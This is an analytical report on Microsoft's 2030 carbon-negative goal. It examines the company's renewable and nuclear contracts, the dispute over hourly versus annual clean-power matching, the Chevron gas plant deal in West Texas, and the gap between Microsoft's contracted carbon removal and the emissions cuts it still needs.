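The 19 gigawatts already running are more than four times Microsoft's average demand in FY25, which was 4.2 gigawatts, but solar and wind farms rarely run at full capacity. If the portfolio averages a quarter of its capacity, a common figure for solar, 19 gigawatts would generate about 42 TWh a year. The full 40 gigawatts would generate about 88 TWh, or more if the portfolio includes a lot of wind. Microsoft's electricity use grew by 24% in FY25, and at that rate it would reach 88 TWh in four years. The remaining projects are due over about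 five years, so growth could absorb the new supply as quickly as it arrives. S&P Global (2026) also expects the unbuilt half of the portfolio to prolong Microsoft's reliance on thermal power plants.

Microsoft has also agreed to buy power from the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, an 835-megawatt nuclear reactor that its owner, Constellation, is restarting. The reactor, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, is next to the unit that had the 1979 accident. It closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation first planned to restart it in 2028, but in 2025 moved the date up to 2027. Microsoft gives no restart date in its 2026 report.

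Crane is a stronger case of additionality than most solar farms, because the reactor had already shut down and its owner needed a buyer for its electricity to restart it. At full power, it would generate 7.3 TWh a year, about a fifth of Microsoft's FY25 electricity use. But it won't count toward the 100% renewable figure, because Microsoft classes nuclear power as carbon-free rather than renewable. It also can't reduce Microsoft's market-based emissions in North America by much, because they were already close to zero in FY25. Crane's main advantage is that it runs at night, but annual accounts don't reflect when electricity is generated.

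### A day with a solar contract

Under annual matching, a company's clean power purchases only have to add up to its electricity use by the end of the year. Hourly matching requires them to cover its use in each hour.

Take a data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner has a contract with a solar farm on the same grid that also generates 2,400 MWh a day. (The numbers are invented, and output is steady within each period to keep the arithmetic simple.)

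| Time of day | Data center uses (MWh) | Solar farm generates (MWh) | Matched in the same hour (MWh) | Left to the grid (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Whole day | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

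If every day looked like this, the owner could claim 100% renewable electricity under annual matching but 50% under hourly matching. Around midday, the solar farm sends the grid 1,200 MWh more than the data center can use, and after dark the data center takes 1,200 MWh from whatever plants are running then.

The owner could close the gap by paying for batteries that store the midday surplus, or by adding contracts for power available at night, such as wind, hydropower, geothermal or nuclear. Buying more solar power would do almost nothing. The last few percent are the hardest to cover, because the owner has to plan for the calmest and darkest weeks of the year.

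Microsoft says its data centers in Douglas County, Washington, already have carbon-free power around the clock, from a combination of new wind power and hydropower storage. Its site there, East Wenatchee, used 0.3 TWh in FY25, less than 1% of the company's electricity. Few other places have so much hydropower nearby.

Microsoft has reportedly considered delaying or dropping its goal of hourly matching by 2030, which it calls "100/100/0". ESG Today's *Microsoft Hits 100% Renewable Electricity Milestone* describes this goal alongside the annual target. Microsoft's fact sheet doesn't give the share of its electricity that it matches by the hour, so outsiders can't tell how far it has to go. At average grid emission rates, every 10 percentage points of its North American electricity left unmatched would add an estimated 0.6 million tons to its Scope 2 emissions. *A smarter way to track and buy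 clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google tracks its clean energy with certificates that record the hour of generation.

### What hourly matching would change

Hourly accounts better describe how a grid works, but that doesn't prove they lower emissions. The argument for lower emissions depends on what companies would buy under them.

With annual matching, a company can buy the cheapest clean electricity available, often solar power in a sunny region. If that region already has plenty of solar, a new solar farm may mostly displace other solar farms at midday and leave gas plants running in the evening. With hourly matching, the company has to pay for power or storage that replaces those gas plants. This costs more, but it creates demand for technologies that a clean grid will eventually need.

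Researchers have used models of whole power grids to test this argument. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026), which collects responses to proposed changes in the accounting rules, reports that supporters of hourly matching cited modeling from Princeton, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency. They said this modeling showed that hourly matching affects how much a company's purchases change emissions on the grid. Opponents cited models that project higher costs, as well as papers from three nonprofits, WattTime, the GHG Management Institute and RMI, on the risk that companies would respond by cutting their purchases of clean power.

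These findings are compatible, because hourly matching could achieve more per company but less overall if enough companies gave up. The models can estimate the cost of meeting the stricter standard, but the number of companies that would pay it is mostly a guess. The risk that the rules are too difficult is smaller for Microsoft than for most companies, because it is large and set the hourly goal voluntarily.

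A few respondents raised a different problem. They cited research that links lower emissions across the grid to a combination of hourly matching, power that can reach the buyer's grid, and new projects. The proposed rules would require the first two, but not new projects. A company could therefore cover every hour of the day by signing contracts with old dams and reactors, without adding any clean power. Failing to add clean power is also the main fault of unbundled certificates.

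### The dispute over the Scope 2 rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposal would keep both ways of counting electricity emissions but tighten the market-based one. Companies would have to match their purchases to their use hour by hour, unless they qualified for an exemption, and buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to their sites. At present, a company can count purchases from a wind farm in Texas toward the electricity used by a data center in Virginia, even though most of Texas is on a separate grid. Microsoft's largest listed site is in Boydton, Virginia, and used 3.1 TWh in FY25, so the delivery rule could affect the company as much as the hourly rule.

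The public consultation ran from October 20, 2025, to January 31, 2026, according to OneStop ESG. Of the 909 respondents who rated the hourly requirement, 22% supported it and 70% gave it little or no support. Among companies, 82% opposed it, while nonprofits were split, with 49% in favor and 45% against.

These figures show the opinions of those who chose to respond, not whether the proposal is right. Nearly half of those who rated the requirement were companies, which would have to do the extra work and might have to report higher emissions. Among data and software providers, which could sell the necessary tools, 81% were in favor, but only 21 answered.

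Nearly all supporters of the hourly matching rule wanted to stop companies from claiming "solar at night". Most opponents feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power or create too much work, and 84% of opponents wanted hourly matching to be optional. Respondents also pointed out that some countries, especially in Africa and Asia, lack the hourly data and certificates the rule would require. This would affect Microsoft, whose contracts leave the most electricity uncovered in Asia.

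Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (July 2026) reported that a second consultation was due later that year and the final standard in 2027. The dispute over the reforms was still open in October, when Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, expected it to influence corporate energy purchases over the coming months and years.

Another standard-setter for corporate climate targets, the Science Based Targets initiative, has moved sooner. Its new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. Holder (2026), in *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, also expected the requirements to significantly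 affect how companies describe their climate work. Disclosure is a milder demand than the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's, because a company could report, for example, 60% hourly matching without having to recalculate its emissions.

Microsoft's public comments on the accounting debate are general. In February 2026, Nakagawa and Walsh wrote that the company would keep taking part in industry forums on carbon accounting, so that its purchases "measured with greater accuracy" would also deliver real reductions in emissions. Both supporters of hourly matching and those who want to count avoided emissions instead could agree with that.

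### Counting avoided emissions instead

Some critics of the proposal want companies to estimate how their decisions change emissions on the grid. A company could add up the emissions from power plants that generate more to supply its data center, then subtract the emissions avoided when its solar farm lets plants generate less.

The solar contract from the earlier example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose the plants supplying the data center at night emit 0.5 tons per MWh, and gas plants emitting 0.4 tons per MWh supply extra power by day. In the last case, the solar farm is on a distant grid in the same country, where it displaces coal plants that emit 0.9 tons per MWh.

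| Effect of the solar farm | Annual matching (tons a day) | Hourly matching with delivery (tons a day) | Added minus avoided emissions (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaces gas on the same grid | 0 | 600 | 120 |
| Displaces only other solar on the same grid | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Displaces coal on a distant grid | 0 | 1,080 | −1,080 |

In the second case, the local grid has so much solar power at midday that the data center's daytime use adds no emissions either.

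Annual matching gives zero in every case, however useful the contract is. Hourly matching gives the same result in the first two cases, although the solar farm does much more good in the first. It also gives no credit for displacing coal on the distant grid, where the same solar farm would help the climate most. The best argument for counting avoided emissions is that it would encourage companies to buy clean power where the grid is dirtiest.

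However, nobody can measure avoided emissions directly. The estimate depends on a model of which power plants would have run without the solar farm, and on the assumption that the farm wouldn't have been built anyway. If that assumption is wrong, the company subtracts emissions it did nothing to avoid. Microsoft identified the same weakness in 2020, when it criticized carbon neutrality based on paying landowners not to cut down trees.

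The Greenhouse Gas Protocol wants to keep the two kinds of figures separate. Its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* says that another of its working groups is developing a separate way to report the impact of actions outside a company's emissions inventory. A few respondents want avoided emissions to replace the market-based method. If that happened, Microsoft could use surplus clean power in other regions to offset its 2.05 million tons in Asia. Its reported emissions could then fall while its Asian data centers drew the same power from the same grids.

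## What Microsoft chose when AI growth and climate goals conflicted

Microsoft's decisions show its priorities better than the rise in its emissions does. The two most relevant to the workers' accusation, both from 2026, are a 20-year contract for gas-fired power in Texas and an internal review of the hourly matching goal.

### The gas plant in West Texas

On June 22, 2026, Chevron announced that its subsidiary Energy Forge One would develop a gas-fired power plant next to a Microsoft data center in West Texas and sell Microsoft the electricity for 20 years. The plant, Project Kilby, would have a capacity of about 2.67 gigawatts, according to the announcement (Power Online, *Chevron Signs 20-Year Power Agreement With Microsoft For West Texas Data Center*, 2026). The developers plan to add this capacity in phases. In April, while the two companies were still negotiating, Fortune (2026) wrote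 that a final deal would be the largest collaboration so far between a US oil and gas giant and a big technology company.

*Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plant will not connect to the public grid at first. It should start supplying power in 2028. According to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026), construction had not begun in June, and Chevron expected to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026. The project could therefore still shrink or fall through.

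Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's New Energies business, said the company could deliver power with certainty and speed at a competitive cost. The location helps with the cost because oil wells in the Permian Basin also produce gas, and the pipelines out of the region are so full that some producers have had to pay to get rid of it. Traders Union's *Chevron signs 20-year Microsoft power deal for Texas AI data centre* reports that Gustavson sees relief for those pipelines as one of the project's main attractions.

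Kilby's yearly emissions depend on how much the plant runs and how efficient it is. Running at its full 2.67 gigawatts all year, it would generate 23.4 million megawatt-hours (2,670 megawatts times 8,760 hours). An efficient gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more electricity, emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while a simpler plant emits 0.5 tons or more.

| Share of full output | Electricity (million MWh) | Emissions at 0.4 tons per MWh (million tons) | Emissions at 0.5 tons per MWh (million tons) |
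|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| 80% | 18.7 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 60% | 14.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

The developers' air permit application suggests emissions at the top of this range. PC Gamer, summarizing a WIRED investigation, reports that the permit would allow more than 11.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If those are US short tons, the usual unit in American permits, that is about 10.4 million metric tons.

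Permits set an upper limit on emissions, and plants normally emit less. Alex Schott of Williams Companies, which is building gas plants for Meta, told WIRED that actual emissions could be two-thirds lower than the permitted figures, according to Futurism. For Kilby, that would mean running at 33% to 41% of capacity. This is possible in the early years, but a finished plant that serves a data center day and night would probably use much more of its capacity. It would need some spare turbines because it couldn't draw on the grid during a breakdown, so 60% to 80% seems a reasonable guess.

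Running at 80% of capacity, Kilby would generate nearly as much electricity as all of Microsoft's North American sites used in FY25, and emit 20% to 50% more than the grid did to supply those sites. Stand.earth's estimate for three gas projects works out to about 3.3 million tons of emissions per gigawatt, or 8.7 million tons for a plant of Kilby's size, which is in the same range.

These figures don't include methane that leaks from wells and pipelines, or account for what would otherwise happen to the gas. Producers sometimes burn off gas they can't sell, and burning that gas in a turbine instead would add little carbon dioxide. But a large new customer for the gas makes it easier for oil companies in the basin to keep drilling.

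Kilby will have no renewable power at first, though Gustavson said Chevron could add solar later. One gigawatt of solar panels at the site would generate about 2.2 million megawatt-hours a year and avoid roughly a million tons of emissions. The panels would save little money on fuel because gas there is almost free, so the main reason to include them from the start would have been the climate.

### Other gas-powered sites and how Microsoft would count them

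Microsoft has signed a letter of intent to use up to 1.35 gigawatts of AI computing capacity at the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia. Nickelsburg (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* that the campus will be off the grid and run entirely on gas generators. A letter of intent is usually a step before a binding contract. If Microsoft took all the capacity and used 80% of it on average, generating the electricity would produce 3.8 to 4.7 million tons of emissions a year, not counting power for cooling.

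Together, Kilby and Monarch could emit 11 to 14 million tons a year, about as much as Microsoft's worldwide location-based Scope 2 emissions in FY25. Stand.earth's total covers three projects, so it includes at least one other project.

Where the emissions appear in Microsoft's accounts depends on who runs the equipment.

| Arrangement | Category in Microsoft's accounts |
|---|---|
| Microsoft runs the gas turbines itself | Scope 1 |
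| Another company runs the turbines and sells power to a data center that Microsoft owns or leases and controls | Scope 2 |
| Microsoft rents computing from a company that runs the data center | Scope 3, purchased goods and services |
| Gas companies extract and transport the fuel | Scope 3, except where Microsoft runs the wells or pipelines |

Kilby belongs in the second row because Chevron will supply the power and Microsoft will operate the data center. Monarch could belong in the second or third row, depending on the final contract.

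The difference matters because renewable energy certificates can lower market-based Scope 2 emissions but not Scope 1. If Microsoft treats Kilby like its other American sites, it could cover the plant's output with wind and solar contracts elsewhere in the country and report almost no emissions for it. Matching the plant's 18.7 million megawatt-hours a year would take about 8.5 gigawatts of solar farms running at a quarter of their capacity.

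Microsoft's location-based figure would still include Kilby's emissions, which should be calculated using the plant's own emission rate because no grid average fits an off-grid site. If Microsoft rents computing at Monarch, those emissions would be combined with emissions from its other purchases, from advertising to consulting, and outsiders would have trouble finding them.

### The review of the hourly goal

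On May 6, 2026, after exclusive talks with Chevron had begun but before the final deal, Bloomberg Government reported that Microsoft might delay or abandon its 2030 goal for hourly matching. People with knowledge of the discussions said the cost and energy demands of data centers had changed views about whether climate commitments made before the AI boom were feasible, but that no final decision had been made.

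A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company was still looking for opportunities to maintain its annual matching goal, but did not comment on the hourly one. The reply was a weak assurance even about the annual goal. Nickelsburg reports that in an interview the same month, Alistair Speirs, general manager of Azure infrastructure, said that matching all of the company's electricity use with renewable energy might be difficult to repeat every year.

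Microsoft is not known to have announced a decision since. The plan in its July fact sheet for becoming carbon negative by 2030 doesn't include hourly matching. That omission proves little, because the company adopted the hourly goal separately, a year and a half after the original pledge.

The contract Microsoft signed with Chevron in June is better evidence. Microsoft may not have formally dropped its hourly matching goal, but the contract is very hard to reconcile with it. Hourly matching requires clean power on the same grid as the data center, and at first Kilby won't be on a grid at all. Unless the site gets a grid connection or enough clean power of its own by 2030, Microsoft can't meet the goal there, whatever it buys elsewhere. That would be a large exception, since Kilby at 80% output would generate half as much electricity as the whole company used in FY25.

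People familiar with the program told Bloomberg that rising AI costs had tightened budgets in many Microsoft divisions, including those working to reduce the company's carbon footprint, and that clean energy projects now faced more financial scrutiny. Microsoft could also have reasons to reconsider the target that are unrelated to AI. Bloomberg's sources said staff had always seen it as a stretch, and Google, which has a similar goal, managed to use carbon-free energy about two-thirds of the time. A company might decide that covering the last hours of the year with carbon-free energy costs too much and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

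This is the most direct evidence that AI and climate work compete for the same money inside Microsoft. Its sources are unnamed and gave no figures for the cuts, so outsiders can't tell whether climate teams lost more than others. Kelly of the High Tide Foundation told Bloomberg that big technology companies regard AI as a fight for survival and are putting every available dollar into it.

### Spending on data centers and on the climate

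Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in FY26, which ended in June 2026. Its Climate Innovation Fund has allocated $815 million since 2020, about what the company spent on property and equipment every two and a half days in FY26.

The two figures measure different things. The $115.9 billion covers offices, replacement machines and servers for ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Microsoft expects to earn money from the assets it buys with that spending, and some of the fund's investments may also pay off.

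The fund is also only part of what Microsoft spends on the climate. The company pays for renewable power over many years, as the plants deliver it. At $40 per megawatt-hour, an invented but plausible price, the 34.5 million megawatt-hours it matched in FY25 would cost about $1.4 billion, much more than the fund spends in a year. But Microsoft would have to buy electricity anyway, so most of that isn't an extra cost, and in some places wind and solar contracts may save it money.

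A fairer measure would be the extra amount Microsoft pays for cleaner options: the premium for low-carbon steel, the added cost of clean power at night, and the full cost of carbon removal. None of the figures above shows this amount separately.

In Washington state, Microsoft has committed more than $100 million to companies and partners working on clean energy, aviation fuel, forestry and carbon removal. It also led private investment in the Southeast Asia Clean Energy Facility, which funds early-stage projects in a region that still relies heavily on coal. Microsoft says the facility has since attracted $230 million from the private sector, more than 100 times the company's initial contribution, which would put that contribution below $2.3 million.

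### The internal carbon fee and suppliers

Microsoft's internal carbon fee should in principle make its managers weigh emissions against growth, because it can make a cleaner option look cheaper to the person choosing. Trellis reported that the 2020 rate of $15 was almost double the previous one. Microsoft redesigned the fee again in 2022, saying it would charge $100 a ton for business travel from the following fiscal year, to help pay for cleaner aviation fuel, and would keep raising the fee at a faster pace through fiscal year 2030 (Microsoft, 2022).

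Business travel is about 1% of Microsoft's headline emissions total. At $100 a ton, the charge on FY25 travel would be about $20 million. The rates on emissions from building and powering data centers matter far more, and calculations show how high they would have to be to change a decision.

The fee's rate could make a real difference to which electricity managers choose. A fee of $15 a ton would add $6 to $7.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a gas plant like Kilby. A fee of $100 a ton would add $40 to $50, comparable to the usual wholesale price of power in Texas, and a manager paying that much extra would seriously consider wind, solar and batteries. But if the fee is based on Microsoft's market-based accounts, the company could match Kilby's power with renewable contracts elsewhere and reduce the fee on that power to zero.

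Construction is less sensitive to a carbon charge. Emissions from capital goods were 9.04 million tons in FY25, so a charge of $100 a ton would come to about $0.9 billion, less than 1% of what Microsoft spent on property and equipment the following year. A charge of that size might lead a manager to choose a cleaner steel supplier, but it probably wouldn't lead Microsoft to build fewer data centers.

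The cloud division also pays the fee to another part of Microsoft, so the company as a whole loses no money. Such a fee can work well for routine purchases, but it has much less effect when top executives have already decided that the company needs the capacity.

Microsoft also tries to influence its suppliers, whose emissions make up most of Scope 3, but the changes it describes in its 2026 sustainability report are fairly gentle. It updated its supplier code to request that suppliers buy cleaner aviation fuel for Microsoft-related travel, where possible, by 2030. It revised its purchasing policy to encourage buyers to work with suppliers whose programs meet its sustainability criteria. In a pilot with 20 factories that make its devices, it found 60 ways to save energy, which together saved 5 million kilowatt-hours, the amount of electricity Microsoft uses in a little over an hour.

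### The case that Microsoft had little choice

Microsoft's best defense is that clean power couldn't arrive quickly enough. A data center with its own gas plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and gas turbines can run at night and in calm weather. Replacing Kilby's output with solar would take about 8.5 gigawatts of capacity, equal to nearly half the renewable capacity Microsoft had running in early 2026, plus a very large number of batteries. No developer could easily deliver that in one place by 2028.

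Microsoft is buying some clean power on the same schedule. It recently signed agreements with We Energies, a Wisconsin utility, for 1.2 gigawatts of carbon-free projects that will start coming online in late 2028, Bloomberg Government reports. Microsoft is building one of its largest AI data centers in Wisconsin. If the projects are mostly solar, they would generate about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, a seventh of what Kilby would produce running at 80% of capacity. Some clean power can therefore arrive by late 2028, but this example doesn't show that Microsoft could get as much as it wants in Texas by then.

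Microsoft has been expanding its data centers faster than it has been signing contracts for the clean power to match them. It says it has been adding about a gigawatt of data center capacity every three months. If those data centers ran at 70% of capacity, each year's additions would use 24.5 million megawatt-hours a year. Matching that would take about 11 gigawatts of new solar capacity or about 7 gigawatts of good wind farms. Microsoft's renewable contracts grew by 6 gigawatts in the year to February 2026. It won't necessarily run short at once, because new data centers take time to fill and it has a backlog of clean power projects still to come online.

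Rivals are making similar decisions. The 11 data center campuses in WIRED's investigation, which include sites linked to Meta and xAI, could together emit more greenhouse gases than Morocco did in 2024. The International Energy Agency expects gas to supply most of the growth in American data centers' electricity demand. Fortune reported in April that Chevron had spent months negotiating with potential customers, so another company might well have bought the power if Microsoft had turned Chevron down. Microsoft's pledge covers its own emissions regardless of what its rivals do.

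Microsoft has also made some sacrifices for its climate goals. It gave up short-term certificates, which made its published figures worse, and it backed the restart of the Crane reactor. A deal with the Swedish company Stegra should give its data center suppliers steel made with up to 95% lower emissions over seven years. In 2025 it added carbon removal projects that it expects to remove more than 45 million tons over three decades, an amount Kilby could emit in five or six years at 80% output. Microsoft has since scaled back the removal program.

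Microsoft's efficiency work has avoided some construction. In FY25 it began using more than 690 megawatts of previously unused power in its existing data centers, which let it run more computing without new buildings. That equals about two months of expansion at its recent pace. Using this capacity also made business sense because Microsoft had already paid for it.

Microsoft is trying to design each new building with 30% less embodied carbon than its standard design. This is a serious target, but it applies to each building and doesn't limit total embodied carbon. If Microsoft met it and built twice as many data centers of the same kind, their embodied carbon would still rise by 40%.

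The steps above make growth cleaner or more efficient, but none of them required Microsoft to grow more slowly. A decision that did would be much stronger evidence that the company takes its climate goals seriously. Examples include delaying a data center until clean power was ready, moving one to a cleaner grid at a higher cost, or turning down a gas contract and accepting less capacity. Cutting executive bonuses when emissions exceeded targets would also count, if the cuts applied to the people who approve new data centers.

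In the data center chapter of its 2026 report, Microsoft describes adapting sites to local climate, water and land, but gives no example of delaying or moving one to reduce carbon emissions. Such cases may exist, since companies don't always publicize projects they put off. The closest example is a new data center in Washington state. Microsoft has a long-term agreement with the power marketer Powerex to supply it with hydro, solar and wind power that matches demand every hour. But Microsoft had already been building in that hydropower-rich area for 20 years, so the cleaner choice didn't require giving up much.

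Microsoft's researchers are studying the opposite approach to Kilby, in which small data centers sit at wind and solar farms and AI work moves to wherever clean power is available. This would reduce the need for new power lines and backup plants. The project is still at the simulation stage, while Microsoft has already signed a 20-year contract for gas power. The terms could still count in the company's favor if they let it buy less gas power as cleaner supplies become available.

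## Whether the 2030 goals can still be met

Microsoft sets its targets by fiscal year, so its 2030 carbon goal applies to the year from July 1, 2029 to June 30, 2030. Its latest emissions figures end five years before that deadline, and by December 2026 the company was almost halfway through fiscal year 2027.

### The cuts that remain

| Million tons | FY20 | FY25 | FY30 target | Cut needed from FY25 |
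|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 3 | 12.31 | 17.41 | Below 6.15 | 65% |
| Scope 1 and 2, market-based | 0.57 | 2.88 | Near zero | Almost all |
| Headline total | 12.88 | 20.29 | About 6.15 | 70% |

Scope 3 emissions grew by about 7% a year between FY20 and FY25. To get below 6.15 million tons, Microsoft would have to cut them by 19% a year for five years. If they stay level in FY26 and FY27, the company would have to cut them by 29% a year for the remaining three years.

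Capital goods are the main obstacle. They accounted for 9.04 million tons of emissions in FY25, nearly 50% more than the 2030 ceiling for all of Scope 3. Even if Microsoft halved emissions in every other Scope 3 category by FY30, emissions from capital goods would still have to fall by 78%, to about 2 million tons.

Microsoft's work on cleaner construction is at an early stage. In 2024 it launched its first data centers built partly of timber, which should have 35% less embodied carbon than steel ones, according to Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report*. In 2025 it finished field tests of two lower-carbon concretes, and it plans to pilot such mixes in selected data centers. These savings don't extend to the servers inside the buildings.

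Cleaner electricity at suppliers could cut emissions more. In 2024 Microsoft changed its supplier code to require 100% carbon-free electricity by 2030 for the goods and services it buys. Suppose every supplier complies and electricity causes half the emissions from capital goods and other purchases, a share invented for illustration. Scope 3 emissions would then fall to about 10.3 million tons, provided Microsoft bought no more than it did in FY25. Even after that very large cut, the total would be about two-thirds above the ceiling.

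Microsoft could also lower its reported emissions quickly by building less, because it counts the embodied carbon of goods in the year it buys them. It has not announced a slowdown in construction.

Reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions are easier to cut. These emissions totaled only 0.40 million tons in FY24, when Microsoft still used short-term certificates. The company could reverse most of the increase since then by buying certificates again or by signing long-term contracts for clean power in Asia, which would benefit the climate more. Scope 1 emissions have risen 45% since FY20, partly because refrigerant emissions more than tripled, but the Scope 1 total is still only 0.17 million tons.

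### How much removal Microsoft has bought

Microsoft will have to remove more than 6 million tons in FY30 if it makes all the promised cuts, and more than 20 million if its emissions stay at their FY25 level.

Microsoft's *Updating our Carbon Removal Portfolio* (2026) lists the contracts the company signed between July 2023 and January 2026, except those since canceled. They total 78.3 million tons, not counting a framework agreement with Rubicon Carbon for up to 18 million tons of nature-based removal.

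The 78.3 million tons would cover almost four years of emissions at the FY25 level, but the projects will deliver them over decades. Microsoft expects the 29 projects it added in 2025 to remove more than 45 million tons over 30 years, an average of 1.5 million tons a year. That average understates what they could remove around 2030, because most of the contracts are much shorter than 30 years. One of the largest, with the developer Fidelis, is for 6.8 million tons over 15 years, or about 450,000 tons a year. Dividing each of that year's long-term contracts by its own length gives a total of about 3.3 million tons a year.

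The next table shows the same calculation for the whole list, except contracts of one or two years. It groups the projects by durability, which is how long the carbon should stay out of the air.

| Durability | Main methods | Contracted (million tons) | Yearly removal if all long contracts ran at once (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: usually under 100 years | Forests and soils | 46.3 | 3.1 |
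| Medium: hundreds of years to 1,000 | Biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| High: thousands of years | Capturing carbon from burned plant matter or the air and burying it | 30.4 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 78.3 | 5.9 |

The total is close to what Microsoft would need if it made all its promised cuts, which seems to be what it planned for. In its 2024 and 2025 reports, Microsoft expected to use close to 6 million credits in 2030, each representing one ton removed, according to Trellis' *What Microsoft learned from purchasing millions of carbon removal credits*.

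| Outcome in FY30 | Emissions (million tons) | Shortfall in removal (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft makes all the promised cuts | 6.15 | 0.3 |
| Scope 1 and 2 fall to zero, Scope 3 stays level | 17.4 | 11.5 |
| All emissions stay level | 20.3 | 14.4 |
| Emissions keep growing at their FY20–FY25 rate | 32.0 | 26.1 |

If Rubicon delivers the full 18 million tons over 15 to 20 years, the shortfalls would shrink by about a million tons a year. That would close the shortfall in the first case but make little difference in the others.

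The 5.9 million tons is also optimistic for FY30. It assumes that every project will be running by then and that none of the shorter contracts will have ended. It also assumes that forests absorb carbon at a steady rate, although young trees absorb little in their first years.

Microsoft has published a rough delivery schedule for the 21.9 million tons of carbon removal it contracted in FY24. It assigned 2.8 million tons to its FY30 goal, 17.4 million to later years and its historical emissions, and 1.7 million to the carbon neutrality it still claimed each year at the time.

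The 2.8 million tons seem high for a single year, because dividing those contracts evenly gives about 1.6 million a year. Microsoft may expect uneven deliveries, or it may plan to save credits from earlier years for FY30. Its 2025 report describes the tons as delivered "in" that year on one page and "toward" it on another. Saving credits would make the goal easier to reach, but Microsoft would then claim a carbon-negative year without removing more than it emitted that year.

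### Delivery and durability

Microsoft used 595,922 carbon removal credits in FY24 and about 600,000 the year before. Each total is roughly a tenth of what it would need in 2030, even after halving its Scope 3 emissions. Many of the credits came from projects that already existed. Microsoft's *California AB 1305 report* (2025), a disclosure required by state law, lists 152,993 tons from a Virginia forest project that began in 2015.

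Deliveries from newer, more durable methods have barely started. *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026), an analysis from the market tracker CDR.fyi, reports that suppliers have delivered about 3% of the durable tons ordered. Microsoft and Frontier, a coalition of companies that jointly buys carbon removal, account for 83% of the orders but only 10% of the deliveries. Total deliveries passed 1 million tons in 2025, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review of that year, so Microsoft and Frontier's members had probably received only 100,000 to 150,000 durable tons between them.

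Microsoft is relying on carbon removal projects that mostly have no record of delivering. This doesn't mean the projects are failing. Brian Marrs, who runs Microsoft's removal purchases, told Trellis in 2025 that nearly all the removal the company had announced that fiscal year would arrive between 2030 and 2050.

Microsoft often signs a contract two to five years before a project starts operating, and some projects never get the financing they need. Cancellations and amendments have already reduced the FY24 contracts from 21.9 million tons to 21.3 million. This 3% loss is small, but many of the projects still face construction and their first years of operation, when more could fail.

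A supplier can also deliver a credit without removing a full ton. Suppose a replanted forest absorbs 100 tons, but the land would have absorbed 30 tons if left alone. The project has removed 70 tons. If the developer assumes the land would have absorbed only 10, it will sell 90 credits. To reduce this risk, Microsoft uses baselines that developers update over time. At a reforestation project in Brazil, for instance, the developer monitors similar land that it hasn't replanted.

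Projects that burn plant matter carry a different risk. Microsoft has contracted for 1 million tons of carbon removal from the Avedøre power station near Copenhagen, where the energy company Ørsted is installing equipment to capture the carbon dioxide from burning crop residues. Trellis points out that burning wood from newly cleared forests at a plant like this could cancel out the benefit.

Low-durability projects account for 59% of the tons of carbon removal Microsoft has contracted. Microsoft classes forests as low durability, even when the contract is for 100 years of storage, because they could release their carbon early. A ton stored in a forest still counts the same in the 2030 calculation as a ton buried deep underground, although much of the carbon dioxide from a gas plant stays in the air for centuries. Microsoft could therefore meet its goal in FY30 and have some of the removal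 undone later.

### Whether Microsoft could buy its way out

Forest credits often cost tens of dollars a ton, while direct air capture costs several hundred. Rink reports that direct air capture has developed more slowly and cost more than many people expected, and that demand for biochar and for bioenergy with carbon capture could keep their prices firm through 2030.

AlliedOffsets, a carbon market data company, estimated that Microsoft had bought or committed to buy close to 69 million tons, worth more than $8 billion, according to WSJ's *Microsoft Feels the Heat as 'Carbon Negative' Goal Looms Nearer*. That works out to about $116 a ton. If emissions stay level, covering the 14.4-million-ton shortfall at that price would cost about $1.7 billion a year, or 1.4% of Microsoft's FY26 spending on property and equipment.

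Microsoft could afford that, but it might not find enough credits to buy. The shortfall is more than ten times the durable removal that all suppliers worldwide had delivered by the end of 2025. Microsoft would have to rely heavily on forest credits, including the kind from existing projects that it gave up in 2025. Its purchases would also push up prices.

Microsoft has estimated in a paper on its carbon removal purchases that, by the end of 2027, developers will have designed all the removal capacity that will be available in 2030. If that is right, Microsoft had about a year left in December 2026 to support new projects that could deliver by the deadline.

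### The slowdown in 2026

Microsoft slowed its carbon removal purchases rather than speeding them up. In April 2026, its staff told some developers that it was pausing purchases, according to two unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). In one case, staff said the reason was financial. Heatmap, a climate news site, reported the pause first, and a Microsoft spokesperson told the site that the company was not indefinitely pausing all purchases.

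Nakagawa then told Bloomberg that the removal program "has not ended" and that the company would continue to build on its existing projects (*Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business*, 2026). She also said that Microsoft might adjust the pace or volume of its purchases. These statements are consistent with the reports of a pause, because Microsoft could honor its old contracts without signing new ones.

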